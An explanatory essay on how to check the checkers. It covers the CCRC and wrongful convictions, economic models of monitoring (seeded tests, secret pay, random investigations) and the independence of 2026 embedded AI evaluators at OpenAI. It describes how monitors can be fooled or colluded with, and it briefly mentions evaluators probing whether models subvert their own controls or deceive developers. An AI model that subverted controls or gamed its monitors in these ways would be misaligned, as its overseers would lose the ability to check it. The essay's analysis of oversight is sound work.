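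The courts adopted mandatory rules for handling complaints in 2008. Brookings (2016) credits the committee's work and those rules with improvements, but this is a judgment rather than a measured result. Repeating the 2006 study would test it much better. The committee left out the Supreme Court, which adopted its own code of conduct only in 2023 and appointed no one to enforce it.

### The commission that questions convictions

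England, Wales and Northern Ireland have a separate body, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), for convictions that the courts may have got wrong. It began work in 1997, after courts had jailed several groups of innocent people for IRA bombings and been slow to free them. The CCRC can investigate a case, order scientific tests and send the case back to an appeal court, which must then hear it.

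Peter Sullivan's case shows why the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) is useful. A jury convicted him in 1987 of murdering Diane Sindall, and the Court of Appeal turned him down in 2021. The CCRC then had semen from the victim's body tested with modern methods, and the DNA belonged to another man. The court quashed the conviction in May 2025, after Sullivan spent 38 years in prison. The court refused to admit the commission's new expert reports on bite marks and on his confessions, because the trial and the first appeal had already covered those subjects.

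The law lets the commission refer a conviction only if there is a "real possibility" that the court will overturn it. The commission therefore has to predict the decisions of the same judges whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. If the court is too reluctant to admit that a jury got it wrong, a commission that predicts the court accurately will be too reluctant to refer cases.

Critics have made this complaint for years. In 2015 the House of Commons Justice Committee told the CCRC to be bolder and to accept that it would lose more cases. In 2021 a commission of inquiry set up by a group of MPs and peers concluded that the CCRC was too deferential to the Court of Appeal and that Parliament should change the test.

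Andrew Malkinson's case made the criticism hard to dismiss. He spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. The CCRC rejected his applications in 2012 and 2020, even though scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing years before the first refusal. After the charity Appeal obtained new DNA evidence, the CCRC referred the case to the court, which cleared him in 2023. Chris Henley, a barrister who reviewed the CCRC's files, found that it could have got the conviction corrected nearly a decade earlier. The CCRC's chair, Helen Pitcher, resigned in January 2025.

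Deference explains only part of what went wrong. The CCRC was also short of money, and Henley criticised the quality of its work. Some prediction of whether a referral will succeed is also reasonable, since hopeless referrals would take up the court's time and raise false hopes. But the commission's success rate is a bad guide to whether it has the balance right. Suppose it has ten doubtful convictions, each with a 30 percent chance of success. If it refers all ten, it can expect seven defeats and three corrected injustices. Referring none would avoid the defeats but leave those injustices uncorrected.

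In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, provisionally proposed a test that would not depend on predicting the court's decision. The CCRC can also be bolder under the existing law. The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year* reports that one CCRC review led to 25 referrals in 2026 of people serving IPPs. These are indefinite prison sentences that Parliament abolished in 2012, but not for people already serving them.

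## If every reviewer needs a reviewer, where does the chain end?

The CCRC exists to catch the courts' mistakes, but in Andrew Malkinson's case it took a charity and an outside barrister to expose the CCRC's own mistakes. Someone could have reviewed the barrister's work too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title's question comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it pointless for a husband to put his wife under guard because he couldn't trust the guards either. If every guard needs another, the chain never ends, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", as Hurwicz put it. One guard can watch several others, but the guards have limited time.

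Hurwicz thought enforcement could still work, because the chain can stop at someone who is honest by conviction or someone who gains by exposing corruption. He described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. Many of these officials hoped for higher office, and the arrests helped their careers.

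Voters can also end the chain by removing a supervisor who tolerates corruption. They have a reason to, since these officials are supposed to protect them. But they have to notice the corruption and care about it more than the other issues on the ballot, which is unlikely for something as obscure as the inspection of audit files.

### What another layer buys

Adding reviewers may still be worthwhile even though the chain has to stop somewhere. If three independent reviewers each miss 20 percent of the faults that reach them, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, get past all three. A fourth such reviewer would reduce this to 0.16 percent.

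These figures depend on the reviewers failing independently. Suppose that 10 percent of the time a shared failure disables all three, perhaps because they have the same funder or the same rule keeps them away from certain files. The rest of the time, each misses one fault in nine. Each reviewer alone still misses 20 percent:

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2

Anyone who tested them one at a time would see no difference from the first case. But together they now miss about 10.1 percent, more than 12 times as many as before:

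0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

A fourth reviewer with the same weakness would barely change this figure, while halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce it to about 5.1 percent. Finding out what the existing reviewers have in common is therefore likely to help more than adding another one.

Arthur Andersen's last peer review had a shared failure of this kind, because the rules on lawsuits excluded the Enron audits. More staff following the same rules would also have missed them.

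Extra layers can also do harm. An inspector who knows that two colleagues will check the same factory may take less care. If all three reason this way and each misses 60 percent of faults, together they miss 21.6 percent, slightly more than one careful inspector would. False accusations also increase if any layer can raise the alarm. Three independent layers that each wrongly accuse 5 percent of sound firms will together accuse about 14 percent of them.

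### Tests with a known answer

A seeded test can end the chain because the person who plants a fault already knows what the inspector should report. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, worked out how to base an inspector's pay on such tests.

In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the customers' bills. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to count the money. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

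The same contract works for a monitor who watches a worker. The owner usually tells the worker to work but occasionally tells him, in secret, to shirk. The monitor gets paid if his report matches the instruction.

Suppose the owner gives the secret instruction 5 percent of the time and watching costs the monitor 1. A monitor who always reports "worked" without watching will be right 95 percent of the time. If the owner pays the same bonus for every correct report, watching is worthwhile only when

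bonus − 1 ≥ 0.95 × bonus

so the bonus must be at least 20. This is a lot to pay every day for a job that costs the monitor 1.

Rahman's contract is much cheaper because it pays more for the rarer answer. A correct "shirked" earns 20, while a correct "worked" earns about 1.05. A monitor who watches receives 2 on average, or 1 after his costs, and a monitor who always gives the same answer without watching also receives 1. Any small increase in both bonuses makes watching the better choice. If the owner plants faults 1 percent of the time, the bonus for spotting one rises to 100, but the average pay is still 2.

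The owner does not need a second monitor to watch the first. If the monitor cheats in a way that changes how often his reports match the instructions, the owner can make the cheating unprofitable. Other cheating may produce exactly the same pattern of reports as honest monitoring would, whatever the worker does. The reports then still expose a worker who shirks, so the owner has no reason to mind.

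The monitor does have to trust the owner, who could save money by lying about the instruction. Rahman shows that with two workers, the owner can arrange the payments so that the monitor and the workers pay only one another, and the owner gains nothing by lying.

Versions of this contract are common. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and the GAO has smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test the patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see who would hand them in.

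Rahman concedes that collusion can defeat the contract. If the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction, neither has to make any effort. KPMG undermined the PCAOB in much the same way by getting lists of inspections in advance. Planted faults also have to look like real ones, or inspectors will learn to recognise them. And planted faults can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

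The contract also fails to reward a monitor who reports a worker for shirking against instructions, because the report doesn't match what the owner asked for. In the model, the worker never does this, since he expects to be caught. A real employer would do better to investigate unexpected reports and pay for the ones that turn out to be true.

### Pay that the firm can't see

A bribed inspector might report every fault planted to test him and still hide a real one, because the firm can tell him which is real. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes secretly varying how much inspectors have to lose, to make bribery harder.

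Suppose a firm gains 40 by breaking the law and loses 100 if the inspector reports it. The inspector's employer detects one false report in five and dismisses whoever wrote it. An inspector paid a salary of 200 would therefore lose 40 on average by lying, so he won't accept a bribe of less than 40. A bribe that large would use up the firm's whole gain, so paying every inspector 200 deters the crime.

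The employer can get the same result for less by paying 200 to only 40 percent of inspectors, provided that the firm cannot tell who they are. In the simplest version of the model, the others get nothing, which in practice would mean no more than they could earn elsewhere. If the firm offers every inspector a bribe of 40, it makes no profit. If it offers a small bribe, the well-paid inspectors will refuse, so it has a 40 percent chance of losing 100, which on average also cancels its gain. Average pay falls from 200 to 80, and the best mix of many different salaries would reduce it to about 47.

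Ortner and Chassang compare this to Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who doesn't know which inspectors are police officers risks arrest whenever he offers a small bribe.

The scheme fails if inspectors can prove to firms what they earn, and a payslip might be enough proof. Paying people differently for the same work may also cause resentment. An employer could avoid both problems by instead varying how closely it checks each inspector's reports. This has the same effect in the model, but each inspector would have to know how closely the employer was checking their reports.

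More secrecy isn't always better, because inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and firms can't see that either. Varying their pay makes some inspectors cheaper to bribe and others more expensive. If the first effect is larger, firms will bribe more successfully than if all inspectors earned the same.

It is hard to tell from crime reports which effect is larger, since a fall in reports could mean less crime or more bribery. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing inspectors who are already paid differently. The employer can work out which mix of salaries, at the same total cost, would produce more reports if firms went on behaving as they do now. A small move toward that mix should reduce crime, because it makes bribes more likely to fail. Ortner and Chassang also mention research from India in which having more women in local government led to more reports of crimes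 against women but fewer actual crimes.

Even when pay is secret, the chain still needs someone honest at the top. The employer in the example has to detect one false report in five, and if it detected only one in ten, every salary would have to double.

### When informants are afraid

A firm or official that can't buy silence may get it by threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider a corrupt official and a subordinate who knows about the corruption. If the authorities investigate only after a complaint, the official can infer from any investigation that somebody complained, so he can threaten severe retaliation if one begins. The subordinate keeps quiet, the authorities receive no complaints, and the official never has to carry out the threat.

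If the authorities sometimes investigate without a complaint, an investigation no longer proves that the subordinate talked. This weakens the official's threat to retaliate, because to keep it credible he would sometimes have to punish someone who had stayed silent, and retaliation harms the official too.

The authorities may also do better by not investigating every complaint. An informant's protection depends on the ratio between the investigation rates for officials with and without complaints against them, so if the authorities act on fewer complaints, they can also investigate fewer of the other officials. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, a corrupt official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if investigated. The best policy is to investigate half of the officials who attract a complaint and about 5 percent of the rest. Acting on every complaint while investigating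 hardly anyone else could deter everyone from complaining, although ignoring half of all complaints would look terrible in a newspaper.

Random inspections can protect informants as well as measure quality. The PCAOB, for example, chooses some of the audits it inspects at random, so an inspection doesn't necessarily mean that an employee talked.

This protection also helps people who make false complaints out of malice. If investigations burden honest officials, more random investigations can even increase corruption, because being honest no longer helps an official avoid them. The number of complaints is a poor measure of corruption. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention a study of eBay in which 99.1 percent of feedback was positive, and they attribute this to fear of retaliation.

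They advise starting with enough unprompted investigations that people start to file complaints, then increasing prompted and unprompted investigations in the same proportion. Because the ratio stays the same, informants are no easier to identify than before, and a change in the number of complaints is a sign that officials are behaving differently.

### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz also imagined three guards in a circle. The first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second, so every guard is watched. But this works only if being watched makes a guard honest, and the three could also agree to share the treasure.

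Some real communities have made a similar arrangement work. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that local people had managed for generations. In the ones that lasted, the monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Where farmers took turns drawing water, the next farmer waited by the canal and watched whether the current one ran over time. Nobody had to pay or supervise him, because any extra water his neighbour took was water he lost. Hurwicz notes that Ostrom and two colleagues disagreed with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought enforcement required an authority above the group.

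Accounting firms' peer reviews also formed a kind of circle, but the reviewers had much less reason to be strict. Ostrom's farmers lost water if they overlooked cheating, and they could see the canal. When Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, the people who stood to lose were investors in Andersen's clients, and most investors can't see an auditor's working papers. A circle is therefore more likely to work when each guard suffers from the others' cheating and can easily see it.

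In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, Braithwaite (2005) applies the idea to whole institutions. He wants audit offices, ombudsmen, courts, ministers and campaign groups to hold one another to account, and to bring in more people when this fails. Each needs enough autonomy that the others can't dominate it and enough capacity to check them. The council of inspectors general lacked that autonomy, since the White House could dismiss its members and withhold its money. Braithwaite recognises that poorer countries often lack the capacity.

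There may be no one above a government's rulers to restrain them. Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017), in *Guarding the guardians*, argue that rulers can still credibly promise to respect people's rights if they share power. More people then benefit from the existing order, which gives them a reason to resist a ruler who breaks the rules, but not necessarily to check whether an inspector has done his job.

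### Outsiders who can contest the deal

The familiarity that makes capture easier can also help an inspector and a firm solve problems together. The usual remedies, such as rotating inspectors, limiting their discretion or having one agency regulate many industries, make both capture and cooperation less likely. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, propose keeping the relationship and adding a public-interest group, such as a trade union in a factory. In the full version, the group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in its negotiations with the firm, and can sue or prosecute as the regulator can.

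The firm would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite also want other groups to be able to compete for the role, so that a group that becomes too friendly with the firm can lose its place. They conclude that some capture is desirable, but they use the word more loosely than Carpenter and Moss, who define capture as working against the public.

Laffont and Tirole use a separate model, about regulated prices, to explain why a watchdog can be useful even if it seldom investigates. An agency tells the public whether a monopoly's costs are high or low, and high costs justify high prices. The agency may lie to help the firm, but consumers can pay to investigate. If they prove that the agency lied, a court corrects the price and the agency loses its income.

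Suppose an investigation costs consumers 10 and proof of a lie is worth 100 to them. They will investigate only if they think at least one in ten of the agency's high-cost reports is false. The agency can therefore lie about that often, but if it lied more, consumers would always investigate. If the government refunds half the cost of investigating, the threshold falls to one in twenty. The subsidy therefore reduces lying even though consumers investigate no more often than before, so a critic who looked only at the number of investigations might think it had achieved nothing.

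The watchdog must also have something to gain from investigating. If taxpayers cover the firm's fixed costs, a lie about those costs doesn't affect the price, so consumers have no reason to investigate and the agency always lies. Laffont and Tirole suggest that this may be why some countries forbid their regulators to subsidise the firms they regulate. Consumers also have more at stake when a decision is more important, whereas a public auditor's reward is hard to set fairly in advance. A reward large enough for exposing inflated prices would be far too large for exposing a minor purchasing mistake.

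But a firm can bribe watchdogs too, as Laffont and Tirole acknowledge. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite's proposals don't take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough. For example, a union with the power to prosecute safety violations might drop a case in return for higher wages. Competition between groups helps only if a rival group can find out about such a deal.

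Braithwaite also discusses letting insiders bring cases themselves. A senior employee who knows that the company is breaking the law can prosecute it when the public enforcer does nothing, and keep 25 percent of the penalty. The money could compensate for a ruined career, and having to convince a court should discourage invented accusations. But this approach only helps where the penalty is large.

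### Does checking the checkers only produce paperwork?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the rapid spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power objected to the general practice of adding reviewers. Examining the work of a hospital or a school directly is difficult and expensive, so auditors tend to examine its systems for controlling that work. The organisation then puts its effort into records that an auditor can check. A second auditor will check the first one's records, and everyone may feel reassured although nobody has examined the care or teaching itself.

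The professional bodies that OPBAS rated fit this objection well, since they were better at keeping records than at supervising their members. But OPBAS noticed the difference, partly by reading case files, and that counts against Power. Records are also sometimes the only evidence that anyone did the work, so it would be a mistake to stop checking them.

Seeded tests and back-checks avoid most of the problem because their results don't depend on how tidy the files are. A seeded test might check whether an airport inspector catches a fake bomb, and a back-check whether a second pollution reading agrees with the first. Even these can become a formality if the tester plants the same few faults every year and publishes the pass rate.

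Secret pay works only as well as the check that exposes false reports. If the employer checks reports by reading files, it will reward inspectors for good files. Unprompted investigations have the same weakness.

Ostrom's farmers don't depend on paperwork because they look at the water themselves. Braithwaite's audit offices and ombudsmen depend on it much more, since they mostly know one another's work through reports. Public-interest groups vary in how much they see for themselves. The residents of a nursing home know whether anyone comes when they ring the bell, but a national charity that receives a copy of the inspector's report may know only what the inspector chose to write down.

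## How dependent are AI's evaluators and regulators on the companies they assess?

Anyone can test an AI model once it is on sale, but outsiders need the developer's permission to see how the company trained the model, how the model behaved in earlier tests and how staff use it internally. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so evaluators depend on them for this access, and often for free computing power, recruits and consent to publish. Most of these ties are well documented, largely because the evaluators disclose them. There is much less evidence about whether these ties have changed any findings.

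### Money and free use of models

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR also evaluates some models without the developer's involvement, as it did with two from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025.

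Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people who build them, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not work on that company's evaluation.

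These rules remove the crudest incentives, but a company can still choose someone else next time, as the plants in Gujarat could. Suppose an evaluator values another year of access at 100 and thinks a harsh report would cut its chance of an invitation from 90 percent to 60 percent. Writing the harsh report would then lose the evaluator 30 in expected value, whether or not it charges a fee. If a law guaranteed access, the evaluator would lose nothing by writing the report.

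This pressure is mostly inferred from the evaluators' position. The closest thing to direct evidence is the METR investigators' statement that worry about future invitations affected some of their judgment calls on the Hugging Face report.

### The pledges of September 2026

Evaluators had long been asking for more access. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that, until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught them. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and outsiders cannot learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

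An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to its staff, systems and documents. After details of the attack came out, Anthropic said it would let such evaluators in. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" on September 12, 2026. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedding outside evaluators.

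Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, tried to define what the companies had promised. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI. The letter asks for at least:

- evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with one, and that control their own reports;
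- several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, who are free to say where they disagree;
- public release of findings and evidence, with only temporary redactions to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

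*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI on September 21, covers seven questions that any agreement has to settle: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure, and how evaluators can escalate a concern. GovAI recommends that companies start immediately with three subjects: how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intended. It wants the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

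OpenAI published its own version the next day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, which is sensible when the problem is a security hole that criminals could use. But OpenAI was writing guidelines for its own assessors, much as the Swedish electricity industry wrote the rules that its regulator later endorsed.

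Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on terms that differ a good deal.

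Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports.

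Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter and narrower job. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, at least one unreleased, and read the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks, but pays Transluce no fee. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

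METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire is not motivated only by OpenAI's money.

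None of this amounts to the access an employee has. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". It adds that the terms fall short of Apollo's own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

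Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read staff Slack messages. She values such conversations because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. Evaluators who see only the documents they request can miss information they don't know to ask for.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators though nobody forced it to, but he insists that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge.

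The evaluators accepted a weak first agreement partly because they expect better access later. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. That is a good reason to accept, but it also gives OpenAI influence over what Transluce writes in January, because the better access will still depend on OpenAI's consent. If the evaluators had refused, however, the public would have learned nothing from the inside, and OpenAI might have found less demanding evaluators.

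Writers often compare embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors work for a regulator and do not need an invitation from the plant.

### Who decides what the public reads

Before the November agreements, companies had a say in what evaluators published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the developers gave METR a wide range of confidential information, and each then approved what METR could disclose.

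OpenAI's new agreements let it ask evaluators to redact confidential information. Apollo says this may include evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to remove any non-public information, a much broader category than the critical interests listed in the forum's letter.

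Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters because the main argument for putting evaluators inside a company was that dangerous behaviour can appear long before a model's release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints there, but the public may not learn of an alarming finding about an unreleased model.

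Apollo can publish something it learned in a conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it also means OpenAI can sometimes keep an accurate account out of the report by declining to confirm it.

In return, the evaluators won the right to describe these limits. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

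The right is valuable, but less so if the company refuses often. Suppose OpenAI declines to confirm 10 statements, all of them damaging. A reader can then treat any refusal as a warning. If it also declines to confirm 40 harmless statements because its lawyers are cautious, only one refusal in five involves a damaging statement, and readers can't tell which. Evaluators could help by saying how important each missing piece of evidence was to their conclusions.

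### Job offers and the independence standard

The forum's written standard for independence, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in. METR and Transluce have already used it. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard misses obvious conflicts (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026). He points out that the checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company they are evaluating or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

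Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic before its stock-market launch was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- A former OpenAI consultant, whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its safety report on the model GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

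Scientific journals usually ask about recent interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the previous 48 months, a rule that would very likely have covered the second and third cases.

The first case is the most worrying, because the research found that patent examiners and rating analysts favoured future employers. But Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have revealed them even though the checklist did not cover them. The report also did not obviously favour Anthropic. It described how far the company was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR says it alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. Investors might have liked the same finding, though, so it remains unclear whether the job talks affected the report.

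The other two people had worked for the company before they evaluated it. A former employee may sympathise with old colleagues, still own shares, or hold a grudge, but also knows where problems are likely to be. An evaluator should disclose a past job at the company, though it seems less dangerous than a pending job offer. Makkai and Braithwaite found that having worked in the industry made little difference to how tough nursing-home inspectors were.

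AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar the company's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival with influence might want an evaluator to be too harsh, but most conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators are designed to prevent leniency. American heart associations let an expert with a tie to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected by that tie.

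AEF-1 does have a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, and a job offer from the company is surely relevant. But a general rule leaves the person with the conflict to decide whether it applies. METR's own policy sets a more demanding test. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's instruction to consider whether a "reasonable person" outside METR who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment.

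Bak-Coleman's hardest objection to answer is that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. Disclosure forms can't remove that reason. In its letter, the forum asks companies not to retaliate, but a company that doesn't renew an agreement can always say its priorities have changed. Long contracts that the company cannot cancel would help more, as would having a public body choose the evaluators.

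### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by October 2, 2026, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling confidential information.

Abdullahi notes that the firings raised questions about AI oversight and independent testing, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the firings were justified. Even when a researcher has broken a genuine confidentiality rule, the company may have enforced it more strictly because the researcher had embarrassed it. An outsider would need to know the rule, what information OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling, and how it had treated other employees who did something similar.

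*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. The evidence is not that strong, but the firings do show how much power a company has over the people an evaluator most needs to hear from.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they say to evaluators. The November agreements give them another reason to be careful. NPR reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, so employees with a complaint about the company would first have to identify themselves to it. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

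Chassang and Padró i Miquel's work on intimidation suggests it would be better if evaluators also interviewed randomly chosen employees in private, because talking to an evaluator would then no longer mark anyone as a complainer. OpenAI could still protect its secrets by limiting what evaluators publish.

### The charge of serving effective altruism

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties to the effective altruism movement as well as to the companies they assess. Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Charities connected to the movement have funded much of the research on AI safety.

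A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to judge their models.

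Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, an AI standards group, has worked for OpenAI, for a university research centre funded by effective altruists and for one of the movement's philanthropic organisations. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspect oil companies. He expects critics to reply that some donors have given away their stakes and some former employees have sold their shares, but argues that the structure would still make it hard for the public to trust the evaluators.

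These ties are mostly on the public record, but it is much less clear which way they would push an evaluator. A donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring report, while a donor who fears human extinction might prefer an alarming one. Neither Bak-Coleman's posts nor the critics Curi describes meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture in either direction.

A shared outlook may influence which questions evaluators ask more than how they answer them. OpenAI's four pilots all concern whether its models are aligned and whether the company would notice if they were not. People who worry most about discrimination, privacy or the effect of chatbots on children might have started with other questions, though Transluce does work on child safety too. A fifth evaluator from the same circle would probably overlook the same questions as the others. In its letter, the forum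 asks for different viewpoints, and a company could meet that request by including an evaluator with no ties to effective altruism. Comparing that evaluator's report with the others' reports on the same model would also be a fairer test of bias than mapping the evaluators' personal connections.

### Regulators and the AI industry

Evaluators can only report problems, but governments can regulate AI companies, so the companies have even more reason to influence governments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt so far to list the ways they might do this. It draws on earlier research and media reports to identify 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, political donations and the revolving door. One example is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company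 Mistral.

They then read 100 news articles and marked every mechanism that appeared. They used 25 articles to check that the list worked and 75 from Reuters to count how common each mechanism was. They found 249 instances across all 100 articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and what they call "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Companies and governments most often justified such conduct by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

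The list is useful for anyone investigating a particular regulator, but the count is weak evidence of how captured regulators are. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure the extent of capture. News articles overrepresent what journalists can see, such as a public campaign, and would miss a regulator who quietly came to share the industry's views. Some of the 249 instances would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. For example, a company does not change a regulator's decision merely by breaking copyright law. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than a count of news stories can support.

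They also describe how technology companies influence their academic critics by funding research, employing professors part-time and sponsoring leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. One of those conferences published their paper, so sponsorship evidently does not keep out all criticism.

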